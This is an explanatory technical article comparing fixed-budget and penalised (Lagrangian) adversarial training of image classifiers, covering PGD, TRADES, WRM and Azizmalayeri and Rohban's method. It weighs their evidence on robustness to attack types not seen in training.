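# Constrained and Lagrangian forms of adversarial training, and robustness to attacks not seen in training

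## Adversarial training, attack families and Lagrange multipliers

Adversarial training makes machine learning models harder to fool. An algorithm alters each training input so that the model does badly on it, and the model then learns to give the right answer anyway. Researchers have developed the method mainly on image classifiers. It protects a model fairly well against the kind of alteration used in training, but much less well against other kinds. For example, a classifier that withstands small changes to pixel values may still fail on a slightly warped or recoloured picture.

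Changing how the training problem is written may narrow the gap in robustness between attacks seen in training and unseen ones. Standard adversarial training sets a hard limit on the size of the alteration to an image. In *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021) replaced this limit with a penalty on size, using a Lagrange multiplier. Against attacks absent from training, they report average accuracy 5.9% higher than the best comparable methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 3.2% higher on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They attribute the improvement to the multiplier. Their work built on *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, in which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) focused on measuring the distance between images more nearly as people perceive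 it. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, use Lagrangian methods for a different purpose, to keep accuracy on unaltered images from falling too far.

### Training against the worst case

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong, although a person would see no difference that matters. Attackers find such inputs using the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

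A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, and the perturbation, δ, is the list of changes the attacker makes to them. Three norms are commonly used to measure its size. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares (Euclidean distance), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. For δ = (3, −4, 0), they are 7, 5 and 4. The budget, ε, is the largest size the attacker may use. An ℓ∞ budget of 8, common on CIFAR-10, lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

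Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and training into one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. S is the set of permitted perturbations, for instance all those whose ℓ∞ norm is at most ε. When S is bounded in this way, the procedure is fixed-budget training. The inner maximisation finds the perturbation in S that gives the highest loss on x under the current parameters. E averages that worst-case loss over the data, and the outer minimisation chooses parameters that make the average small. If the final value is close to zero, hardly any perturbation in S can fool the model. The formula gives no guarantee for perturbations outside S.

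Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and takes a small step that raises the loss. If the step exceeds the budget, the attack moves the perturbation back inside, which is called projection. It then repeats the process from the new point. To see whether PGD was missing far worse perturbations, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence, though not proof, that PGD comes close to the worst case any gradient-based attack can find inside S.

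On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven PGD steps per picture and a budget of 8. The network's clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered pictures) was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same network after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy (accuracy on pictures altered by a stated attack) was 45.8% against 20-step PGD. They also tried training on an attack that needs less computation because it takes only one large gradient step. With a large budget, the network fitted the narrow set of examples this attack produces and showed no robustness to PGD. So a model can overfit to its training attack even when the test attack stays within the same budget.

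### Attack families

An attack family is a set of perturbations of the same kind. The ℓp attacks (ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞) change each pixel value separately and limit the size of the overall change, as measured by a norm. Most of the literature on defences is about these attacks.

The StAdv attack (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018, *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*) warps an image by taking each pixel's value from a slightly displaced position in the original. A penalty on differences between neighbouring displacements keeps the warp smooth. Xiao and colleagues point out that shifting an image by one pixel gives a large ℓ2 distance even though the image looks the same. A small ℓ2 budget therefore excludes many changes that nobody would notice.

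*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduces ReColorAdv, which applies one function to the colour of every pixel, so all pixels of the same red turn the same lighter red. Because the change is uniform, it can be larger than a pixel-by-pixel change before people notice it.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, adapted an elastic attack, which warps the image, and added four new attacks. The JPEG attack converts small patches of the image into frequencies, as the JPEG file format does, and perturbs those. The fog and snow attacks overlay simulated weather tuned to mislead the classifier, and the Gabor attack overlays patterned noise tuned the same way.

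Whether an attack is unseen depends on the training run. A warp, for example, is unseen for a model trained only on pixel changes. Kang and colleagues define an unforeseen attack as one that is unknown to the defence's designer and leaves the true label unchanged in a person's judgement. The second condition is needed because an attacker who may paint the whole picture grey can defeat any classifier. The boundaries between attack families are partly a matter of convention. Kang and colleagues count ℓ1 attacks as unforeseen for models trained under ℓ2 or ℓ∞, although all three are pixel-wise changes. As a real case, they cite online advertisers who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts.

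Training against one attack family gives some protection against others, but that protection shrinks as the training perturbations get larger. Kang and colleagues trained ImageNet-100 models at a range of budgets and scored them against six unforeseen attacks, on a scale where 100 roughly matches a model trained on the test attack itself. Ordinary training scored 14.0. Training under ℓ∞ with a budget of 4 raised the score to 42.3, but a budget of 32 lowered it to 31.8, even though the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1. Training under ℓ2 did better, peaking at 50.7. Any test of a new objective has to account for the norm and size of the training perturbations, because both affect the result even without a multiplier. Laidlaw and colleagues used a stricter measure, which counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in a set. With five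 attacks in the set, an ℓ∞-trained ImageNet-100 classifier scored 0.5%.

### Constraints, multipliers and prices

Take a toy version of the attacker's problem. A perturbation of size r produces a loss of 6r − r², and the budget is 2. Without the budget the attacker would choose r = 3, for a loss of 9. With it, the best choice is r = 2, for a loss of 8. The condition r ≤ 2 is a constraint. The Lagrangian moves it into the objective, with a weight λ called the multiplier:

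6r − r² − λ(r − 2)

The attack size r no longer has a limit, but each unit of size now carries a penalty of λ. The attacker's best size is then 3 − λ/2. If λ = 0, the best size is 3, which exceeds the budget of 2. If λ = 4, it is 1, which uses only half the budget. If λ = 2, the attacker chooses size 2 without being limited to it, the same size as under the constraint.

A dual update can find this value of λ when it isn't known in advance. After each round, the update adds to λ a multiple of the amount by which r exceeds the budget, keeping λ at or above zero. If λ starts at 0 and the update adds the full excess each time, the attacker's sizes are 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125, while λ rises from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. If λ had started too high, r would have been below the budget and the same rule would have lowered λ. With a budget of 4, the attacker's preferred size of 3 is within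 the limit, so λ stays at 0.

The multiplier λ also measures how fast the best attainable loss rises with the budget. Raising the budget from 2 to 2.1 raises that loss from 8 to 8.19, or 1.9 per unit of budget. Raising it only to 2.01 gives a rate of 1.99. As the budget increase shrinks, the rate approaches 2, which is the value of λ.

This is no accident of the numbers. Let f(r) be the loss at size r, r(ε) the best size under budget ε, and V(ε) the loss it achieves. When the budget binds, the attacker uses all of it, so r(ε) − ε is zero and one can subtract any multiple of it for free:

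V(ε) = f(r(ε)) − λ(ε) · (r(ε) − ε)

When ε increases a little, the best size r changes, but r already maximizes f(r) − λr, so a small change in it has no first-order effect. The multiplier λ changes too, but it multiplies a term that equals zero. Only the direct effect of ε remains, and its coefficient is λ, so V′(ε) = λ. Queen Mary University of London's *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* proves the general result for smooth problems with a unique solution. It also explains the name "shadow price", since the multiplier on a raw material is what a firm would pay for one more unit of it. Azizmalayeri and Rohban base their theoretical argument on the same identity, with λ as the rate at which the worst-case loss grows with the attacker's budget.

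The toy problem's loss curve bends in only one direction, so for every budget that binds, some fixed penalty weight reproduces the constrained answer. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a case where no fixed weight does. The problem is to minimise cos x for angles between 0 and 90 degrees, subject to sin x being at most 0.5, and the answer is 30 degrees. Replacing the constraint with a fixed penalty changes the objective to cos x + c sin x. For every c below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, which violates the constraint. For every c above 1, it is at 0 degrees, which satisfies the constraint by far more than necessary and gives the worst possible value of cos x. The correct multiplier is about 0.58, but using it as the fixed weight still gives 90 degrees. A dual update reaches 30 degrees with some damping, but doesn't converge without it.

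Deep networks have loss surfaces at least as difficult as this, so a weight chosen before training (a fixed penalty weight) and a multiplier that is updated in response to constraint violations (a learned multiplier) may lead to different models. Ramirez and colleagues describe a fixed penalty weight as a learned multiplier whose dual update has a step size of zero.

### TRADES, the standard fixed penalty

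The best-known fixed penalty weight in adversarial training controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the identity that a classifier's error under attack equals its ordinary error plus its boundary error. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that a permitted perturbation can push across the decision boundary.

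Accuracy on unperturbed inputs and robustness to attack can conflict. In one toy example, the inputs lie on a line and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. The perfect classifier makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so an attacker who can move inputs by ε can change every prediction. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, but no attack can increase its error.

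Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

min over f of E[ L(f(x), y) + w · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term is the loss on the unaltered picture x. The second compares the model's output on x with its output on an altered picture x′ within the budget, and is large when the two disagree. It makes no use of the correct label. The weight w, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, stays constant throughout training. They varied it for a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD:

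| Weight w | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising w from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points and raised robust accuracy by 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points and raised robust accuracy by 6. On MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, raising w over the same range lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The trade-off depends on the task, so a developer can't tell from w what clean accuracy to expect before training a model and measuring it. Robey and colleagues criticize penalty methods in general for this, among other things.

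### Two places for a multiplier

In the min-max objective, the inner problem is to alter the image and the outer problem is to adjust the model. A Lagrange multiplier can be used in either problem, and both uses are called "Lagrangian".

In the inner problem it puts a price on the size of the perturbation. Azizmalayeri and Rohban replace the search within a budget by

max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ‖δ‖

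where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm. This is a penalised attack. Laidlaw and colleagues also use one, but they measure size by LPIPS, a distance that compares the internal activations of a neural network on the two images, and they charge only for the part that exceeds a threshold. In both cases λ helps to decide which altered pictures the model trains on: a low price yields large perturbations and a high price small ones.

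In the outer problem the multiplier acts on the clean loss. Robey and colleagues minimise the worst-case loss on the condition that the average loss on unaltered pictures stays at or below a level ρ. The corresponding Lagrangian is

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + ν · ( E[ L(θ, x, y) ] − ρ )

Here ν changes how much the unperturbed images count in the parameter updates, while the set of permitted perturbations stays the same. TRADES also weights the clean loss, but with a fixed weight. Dividing its objective by w gives the clean loss a weight of 1/w without changing which model is optimal.

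Only the inner multiplier directly affects which perturbations a model is trained on, so it is the more obvious way to improve results on unseen attacks. An outer multiplier could help only indirectly, by changing the balance between clean and perturbed images.

A multiplier can be learned or fixed wherever it appears. Azizmalayeri and Rohban call their λ a constant Lagrange multiplier. It follows the same preset schedule for every picture and is not adjusted when the budget is violated, so in the terms of Ramirez and colleagues it is a fixed penalty, despite the word "Lagrangian" in the paper's title. Keeping clean accuracy at its required level with a learned ν would therefore not show that a fixed λ protects a classifier against warped or recoloured pictures.

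## A fixed perturbation budget compared with a price on perturbation

A budget limits the perturbation of each training example separately, while a penalty on perturbation size applies at the same rate to all examples. The two can therefore produce different perturbations even when they allow the same average perturbation size. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) developed the theory of the penalty version in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* and trained networks with it, using a method they call WRM.

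### The penalised attack in WRM

WRM replaces the loss on a training example z₀ with the value of a penalised attack:

φ_γ(θ; z₀) = sup over z of { ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z₀) }

Here ℓ is the loss, z is the altered example, c(z, z₀) is the cost of changing z₀ into z, and γ is the multiplier. "Sup" means the least upper bound, which is the maximum whenever one exists. The cost is usually the squared Euclidean distance between the two pictures, but it is infinite if the label changes, so the attacker can alter only the picture. Training minimises the average of φ_γ over the data, with γ as a fixed penalty weight.

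The training loop is the same as in PGD training, except for the attack. The attack runs gradient ascent on ℓ − γc, starting from the unaltered image. It needs no projection because the cost term penalizes larger perturbations. Sinha and colleagues used 15 ascent steps in their supervised experiments.

The theory behind WRM concerns changes to a whole dataset. Imagine the data as piles of probability, one pile per example. The Wasserstein distance W between two distributions is the lowest average cost of moving the piles of one onto the other. An attack turns the data distribution Q into some other distribution P, and the condition W(P, Q) ≤ ρ means that the attacker can do this at an average cost of ρ or less. Proposition 1 of the paper connects this average budget to the price:

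sup over P with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ of E_P[ℓ] = inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_Q[φ_γ] }

The left side is the highest average loss an attacker can cause with average budget ρ. The right side is WRM's training objective plus γρ, minimised over γ ("inf" is the counterpart of "sup" for minimisation).

It is easy to check that the right side of this equality is an upper bound for every γ. If an attack has average cost C ≤ ρ, adding the nonnegative term γ(ρ − C) to its average loss can't lower it. The sum equals γρ plus the average of ℓ − γc, and φ_γ is the largest value ℓ − γc can reach on each example. The bound is exact at the best γ because the attacker may split an example's probability between two altered pictures.

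For a given γ, the attacker's problem splits into a separate problem for each example, because the total penalty is the sum of the penalties on individual examples. WRM can therefore train on one example at a time, even though its theory is about distributions.

### One price means an average budget

Suppose the loss on an example rises by 2 for each unit of perturbation size r, and the attacker's objective subtracts a penalty of γr², with γ = 2. The attacker maximises 2r − 2r² and chooses r = 0.5. If training then flattens the loss to a slope of 1, the attacker maximises r − 2r² and chooses r = 0.25. For any positive slope, the chosen r is the slope divided by 2γ. With a fixed budget of 0.5, the attacker would use all of it in both cases, because the loss still rises with r.

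A constant γ therefore weakens the attack as the model becomes more stable. Keeping the perturbation at 0.5 after the slope has fallen to 1 would require lowering γ to 1, the kind of correction a learned multiplier makes. Sinha and colleagues knowingly gave up control of ρ in exchange for an easier problem. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* that a fixed multiplier may be optimal for some budget but is not guaranteed to be even close to optimal for the budget a developer wants.

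The same arithmetic applies across examples. If one example has slope 2 and another slope 1, a penalty of 2 per unit of squared perturbation gives perturbations of 0.5 and 0.25. Their mean square is 0.156, so a fixed budget with the same mean square would perturb both examples by 0.395. The penalized attack raises the average loss by 0.625, against 0.593 for the fixed budget, because it perturbs the example with the steeper loss more, until a further increase in squared perturbation would raise the loss equally on either example.

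The difference is larger when the loss is misclassification rather than a smooth function. If three correctly classified points lie 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 from the decision boundary, an attacker with a budget of 0.4 per point can cause only the nearest to be misclassified. An attacker with an average budget of 0.4 can use a total of 1.2 across the three points. Moving the first two to the boundary uses 0.7, and the remaining 0.5 is enough to move half of the third point's probability, so 2.5 of the 3 points are misclassified.

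*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2021) shows that choosing which points to perturb under a fixed budget is a fractional knapsack problem. The attacker starts with the points that need the smallest perturbations to be misclassified, and perturbs only a fraction of the last point's weight if the remaining budget doesn't cover all of it. At most one point needs to be split, so splitting makes a large difference with three points but very little with thousands.

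The example limits the average distance. If it instead limited the average squared distance to 0.4² = 0.16, the attacker would have a total budget of 0.48. The first two points would use 0.29, and the remaining 0.19 would cover 0.19 of the third, for a total of 2.19 points. Squaring makes distant points use a larger share of the budget, which brings the attack closer to a per-point limit. Researchers write p for the power to which they raise the distance before averaging. At p = ∞ only the largest perturbation counts, and Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, point out that this case is ordinary fixed-budget training. For any finite p the attacker is strictly stronger than at p = ∞ with the same radius.

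*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much stronger an attack becomes when the limit applies to the average perturbation instead of to each image. The attacks targeted a pretrained CIFAR-10 classifier with 84.6% clean accuracy, using an ℓ∞ radius of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Accuracy fell to 55.5% when the limit applied to each image, 25.2% when it applied to the root-mean-square perturbation (p = 2), and 12.9% when it applied to the mean (p = 1). The search for the last two attacks allowed changes of up to 32 in a single image, so some of the extra successes may come from changes that a person would notice.

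An attack can perturb different examples by different amounts without a price on perturbation. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* derives such an attack directly from the average budget, and it is accurate when the budget is small. For p = 2, the size of each example's perturbation is the budget times the example's gradient size, divided by the root-mean-square gradient size over the data. For the two examples above, with slopes 2 and 1 and a budget of 0.395, this again gives 0.5 and 0.25.

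Bai, He and colleagues built this attack into a version of TRADES and used it to fine-tune networks that already resisted fixed-budget attacks. The networks became more robust to average-budget attacks and kept their robustness to fixed-budget ones, though models pretrained on tens of millions of synthetic images gained less. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) instead sets a separate hard budget for each example, based on its estimated vulnerability. If a method that penalizes perturbation size beats a fixed budget, the reason could be that the size varies across examples, which a developer could achieve without a multiplier.

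### Why a high price makes the attack solvable

A high enough price γ removes the separate peaks that stop gradient ascent from reliably finding the worst perturbation. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then the loss has an upward curvature of at most L in every direction. If the cost has a second derivative of at least 1 in every direction, subtracting γ times the cost from the loss leaves an upward curvature of at most L − γ. When γ is greater than L, the objective curves downwards everywhere, so it has one peak, and gradient ascent converges to it quickly.

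The threshold depends on the scale of the cost. Half the squared distance has curvature 1 and the plain squared distance has curvature 2, so the threshold is L for the first and L/2 for the second. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain squared distance.

Sinha and colleagues prove that, above the threshold, training approaches a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The proof needs a smooth loss. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, so the gradient of a network built from them can jump. Finding the exact worst perturbation for such a network is also NP-hard, and Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units such as ELUs. In a small test on two-dimensional data with circular symmetry, WRM produced a symmetric decision boundary with ELUs but a lopsided one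 with ReLUs.

Concavity also makes a certificate possible. Because the right side of Proposition 1 is an upper bound for every γ, computing φ_γ on a set of test examples gives

average worst-case loss ≤ γρ + average of φ_γ

for any average budget ρ. An attacker who may spend at most ρ on each example also stays within the average, so the same number covers fixed-budget ℓ2 attacks of size √ρ. The bound is tightest when ρ equals the average cost that the penalised attack actually incurs. If γ is too low for concavity, gradient ascent may stop at a minor peak. The computed φ_γ is then too small, and the certificate may be false.

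A version of the certificate that covers new data adds an error term to account for the limited size of the training set. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this term may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out of their plots.

The certificate bounds the loss, which is an imperfect guide to accuracy. With ten classes, a correct prediction that spreads its probability almost evenly has a cross-entropy near 2.3, while a wrong prediction that splits nearly all its probability between the right class and a slightly preferred wrong one has a cross-entropy of about 0.69. Le and colleagues prove that, at any positive budget, a model with almost no robust accuracy can have a lower worst-case cross-entropy than a model with perfect robust accuracy. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in which the one with the lower worst-case cross-entropy had the lower robust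 accuracy. Their proof also covers p = ∞, so fixed-budget training shares this weakness.

More seriously for WRM, the prices that guarantee concavity may be too high to be useful. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that such prices keep the altered pictures so close to the originals that training is almost the same as ordinary training. Computing L for a real network is also intractable. Upper bounds on a simpler quantity, how fast the output changes with the input, reach about a million for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Those bounds are loose, but a price of a million would shrink the perturbation of 0.5 in the example above to one millionth. At the lower prices used in practice, the penalised attack is a heuristic, like PGD.

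### Budgets that no price reproduces

If the loss is 1 for a misclassified point and 0 otherwise, an attacker with a hard budget of 0.4 can't raise the loss above 0 on the point that lies 0.5 from the boundary. At a price of γ per unit of distance, the attacker moves the point by the full 0.5 if γ is below 2 and doesn't move it if γ is above 2, so no price produces a perturbation of 0.4.

The multiplier bound for this point is the smallest value of 0.4γ + max(0, 1 − 0.5γ), which is 0.8 (at γ = 2). The true value under the hard budget is 0, so there is a duality gap of 0.8. An attacker who can split the point's probability closes the gap by moving 80% of that probability a distance of 0.5, which gives an average distance of 0.4 and a loss of 0.8. Proposition 1 is therefore exact for average budgets over distributions, but it doesn't make WRM equivalent to fixed-budget training.

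The three-point example has the same kind of jump. At any price between 1 and 2, the attacker fools two points at an average cost of 0.23. At any positive price below 1, it fools all three at an average cost of 0.57. The average cost equals a budget of 0.4 only if the price is exactly 1, where the attacker is indifferent about fooling the third point, and the attacker moves half of that point's probability mass.

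Smooth losses can behave similarly to the extreme case of a loss that jumps from 0 to 1. If the loss is flat near the original picture and steep further out, the best perturbation can jump from small to large as the price falls. Training at any fixed price then never uses the intermediate sizes on that picture, whereas a hard budget can impose any of them.

The form of the penalty also affects the size of the perturbation. If the loss rises linearly with slope s and the penalty is γ times the perturbation size r, rather than its square, the attacker maximises (s − γ)r. The best perturbation is zero when γ exceeds s, and it grows without limit when γ is smaller. At γ = s every size is equally good. A squared penalty keeps the best perturbation finite because it eventually outgrows any loss with a bounded slope. Azizmalayeri and Rohban penalise the unsquared ℓ2 norm, so where the loss is close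 to linear, the size of their perturbations depends heavily on the number of attack steps, which they set to five.

In general, the loss must not grow faster than the cost. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) applies the theory to language models and requires the loss to be at most a constant plus a multiple of the cost. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) excludes every p below 2 because the squared error then outgrows the cost of moving the data, which makes the worst-case loss infinite.

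### What happened on MNIST

Sinha and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with ELUs on MNIST and compared WRM with ordinary training and three fixed-budget methods, including PGD training. To choose a comparable budget, they trained WRM first, measured the average squared distance its attack moved the training images, and set ε for the other methods to the square root of that average. This budget matches the perturbations for the finished WRM model. Earlier in training, WRM's same penalty weight could have produced larger or smaller perturbations, while ε stayed constant for the other methods.

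With the chosen penalty, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. Every method reached at least 99% clean accuracy. Sinha and colleagues then attacked the models with PGD under fixed ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. All the adversarially trained models did better than the ordinary one, and WRM had the lowest error under both norms, although its training used only an ℓ2 penalty and no hard limit on the perturbation. The ℓ∞ result is some evidence of robustness beyond the training norm. But this is a mild test, because both norms measure pixel-by-pixel changes and the other methods compared also used ℓ2 in training.

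They also ran the penalised attack on the trained models. For a given penalty weight, the attack moved the test pictures the least on the WRM model, and the distances differed by orders of magnitude between training methods. By the slope rule, the WRM model therefore had the flattest loss around the test pictures.

WRM's advantage did not extend to large budgets. When Sinha and colleagues halved the penalty on perturbation, the inner problem lost strong concavity on more than 10% of the training images, and the differences between WRM and the other ℓ2-trained methods became less clear. They also compared WRM with ℓ∞-trained methods, setting the budget for those methods to the average ℓ∞ size of WRM's perturbations. WRM matched these methods when the training budgets were small. As the budgets grew, it did better on unaltered images and against small attacks, but worse against large attacks,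 especially ℓ∞ ones.

A mismatch of norms could explain part of that last result, since WRM was compared with models trained on the same norm as the attack. But Sinha and colleagues saw similar trends when they gave WRM a squared ℓ∞ cost. That cost doesn't add curvature in every direction, so they had to use an approximate solver without guarantees. Their explanation is that WRM becomes another heuristic when the attacker is strong.

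Sinha and colleagues also tested an agent under conditions that had not occurred in training. They trained it to balance a pole on a cart for up to 400 time steps, and perturbed the state of the system during training with a price on perturbation. With the pole's mass doubled, the agent lasted 334 steps on average, compared with 150 for an agent trained without perturbations. With gravity five times as strong, it lasted 399 steps, compared with 190. They did not compare it with a fixed-budget agent because they could not define an equivalent ε for this task. The experiment therefore shows that training on perturbed states helped, but not whether the price contributed.

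### A direct comparison on CIFAR-10

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the two approaches more closely on natural images. They started from a network already trained on CIFAR-10 and continued training it with either a penalised attack using the squared ℓ2 cost or an attack with a fixed ℓ2 budget of 0.5 (on pixel values from 0 to 1). Both attacks used the same number of steps and the same rule for choosing step sizes. The researchers tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, at a budget of 0.5. They also measured accuracy on pictures with noise, blur, simulated weather and similar corruptions that no attacker had tuned. The last two rows of the table use the same penalty with better searches for the worst perturbation.

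| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | On corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.2% | 81.9% |
| Fixed budget | 90.1% | 50.3% | 79.9% |
| Penalised attack | 90.1% | 48.9% | 79.2% |
| Penalised, shared search | 91.4% | 54.5% | 83.2% |
| Penalised, learned map | 91.4% | 57.7% | 82.8% |

With the basic search, the penalty did slightly worse than the fixed budget, both under attack and on the corrupted pictures. The 1.4-point gap is weak evidence that the penalty is worse, because the fixed-budget model had trained at exactly the budget of the attack and only one penalty weight was tested. But if a penalty by itself gave broad robustness, it should have done better than the fixed budget on the corrupted pictures.

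The improved searches use a property of the optimal attack, which is that no reassignment of the altered pictures among the originals can lower the total squared distance. Running gradient ascent separately on each picture often violates this condition, so the attack moves pictures farther than necessary. The shared search can also replace a picture's altered version with one found from another picture in the batch, if that gives a higher loss after subtracting the distance penalty. The learned map is a network that produces all the altered pictures and is built so that they always satisfy the condition.

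With these searches, the penalised method beat the fixed budget by 4 to 7 points under AutoAttack and by about 3 points on corrupted images. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did not test fixed-budget training with a comparably improved search, so the gain may come from finding more damaging perturbations rather than from penalising them. The three penalised rows use the same penalty weight and cost function but differ by almost 9 points under AutoAttack, so the quality of the search made more difference here than the choice between a penalty and a budget.

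## The case that the penalty itself gives broader robustness

Azizmalayeri and Rohban's classifiers, trained with a penalised attack, beat models trained with a fixed ℓ2 budget by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 on ImageNet-100 against attacks not seen in training. This is a much better result than Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues got from a penalised attack.

Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual adversarial training (PAT) combines the LPIPS distance with a penalised attack. They credited the distance measure for PAT's broad robustness, and used the penalty because moving a picture back inside an LPIPS budget takes many extra passes through a network. Azizmalayeri and Rohban suspected that the penalty mattered more than the distance measure. They kept the penalty, replaced LPIPS with the ordinary ℓ2 norm, and found that average accuracy against unseen attacks went up.

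### Why a penalty, and why a plain one

Azizmalayeri and Rohban describe fixed-budget training's weakness against unseen attacks as overfitting to the training attack. One remedy is to train on several perturbation sets, but a model trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks still isn't specifically protected against warps. Another is to choose a broader set, as PAT does with LPIPS.

One objection to LPIPS is that it favours some perturbations over others. It compares images using the internal layers of an image classifier, which respond mostly to the object in the picture, so changes to the background alone incur a smaller penalty. A model trained on the resulting attacks may then overfit to background changes. The ℓ2 norm weights every pixel equally, so only the loss determines where the attack concentrates.

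To measure the bias, they used a segmentation network to estimate the probability that each pixel belongs to the main object. They then divided the average perturbation in the foreground by the average in the background, weighting pixels by these probabilities. A ratio above 1 means that foreground pixels change more on average. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was 1.42 with LPIPS and 1.69 with ℓ2. On ImageNet-100 it was 1.06 with LPIPS and 1.16 with ℓ2.

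On ImageNet-100, using LPIPS instead of ℓ2 shifts the attack only modestly towards the background. Both attacks still change the foreground more, but the LPIPS attack spreads its changes more evenly between the two regions. Calling it biased therefore assumes that the ℓ2 attack is neutral. The measurement also can't show that the shift makes the trained model less robust.

The remaining choice is how to set the penalty weight λ. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack also subtracts a multiple of the perturbation's size, but it searches for a separate λ for each picture until it finds the smallest perturbation that fools the model. Azizmalayeri and Rohban argue against doing this in training because the search is too slow for large datasets, and because a model trained only on the smallest successful perturbations learns little about larger ones, which real attackers can also use. Their small experiment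 with three CIFAR-10 classes supports the second reason.

The method uses the same schedule for the penalty weight λ on every image. The theoretical argument is that a fixed λ stops the loss from rising sharply when an attack is slightly larger than those in training.

### The attack step by step

The penalised attack uses the margin loss instead of cross-entropy. The margin loss is the highest raw score of any wrong class minus the raw score of the right class, where raw scores are the classifier's outputs before they are converted to probabilities. If the right class scores 7 and the highest-scoring wrong class scores 4, the loss is −3. The loss becomes positive when the model makes a mistake. Unlike the margin loss, cross-entropy flattens out when the model is very confident and correct, which leaves an attack little gradient to follow.

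The attack starts from small random noise and takes five steps. At each one it computes the gradient of the margin loss minus the penalty, divides it by its largest absolute entry, multiplies it by the step size and adds the result to δ. With the default settings, the price and the step size change as follows, where λ and α are the values the developer chooses:

| Step | Price on size | Step size |
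|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10λ | 1.00α |
| 2 | 0.16λ | 0.63α |
| 3 | 0.25λ | 0.40α |
| 4 | 0.40λ | 0.25α |
| 5 | 0.63λ | 0.16α |

The low penalty weight at the start lets the attack move quickly to a region of high loss. Later steps put more weight on reducing the perturbation, and because these steps are smaller, the image is less likely to stop fooling the model. Azizmalayeri and Rohban say the attack needs at least five steps to both reach high loss and reduce the perturbation.

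The penalty's gradient is λ times a vector of length 1 pointing away from the original picture. It therefore pulls the perturbation back equally hard whether δ is large or small, unlike the squared penalty in WRM, whose pull grows with distance. Dividing the combined gradient of the loss and the penalty by its largest entry removes its overall length. A steeper loss therefore changes only the direction of the step, by increasing the loss's weight relative to the penalty.

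This normalisation also puts a hard limit on the perturbation, although the attack has no projection. No colour value can change by more than the step size in one step, and the five step sizes add up to 2.44α, so every perturbation stays within 2.44α of the starting noise in the ℓ∞ norm. Azizmalayeri and Rohban don't report the values of α or λ they used, so it is unclear how often this limit matters. If it often does, the method relies partly on a fixed perturbation budget, not only on the penalty.

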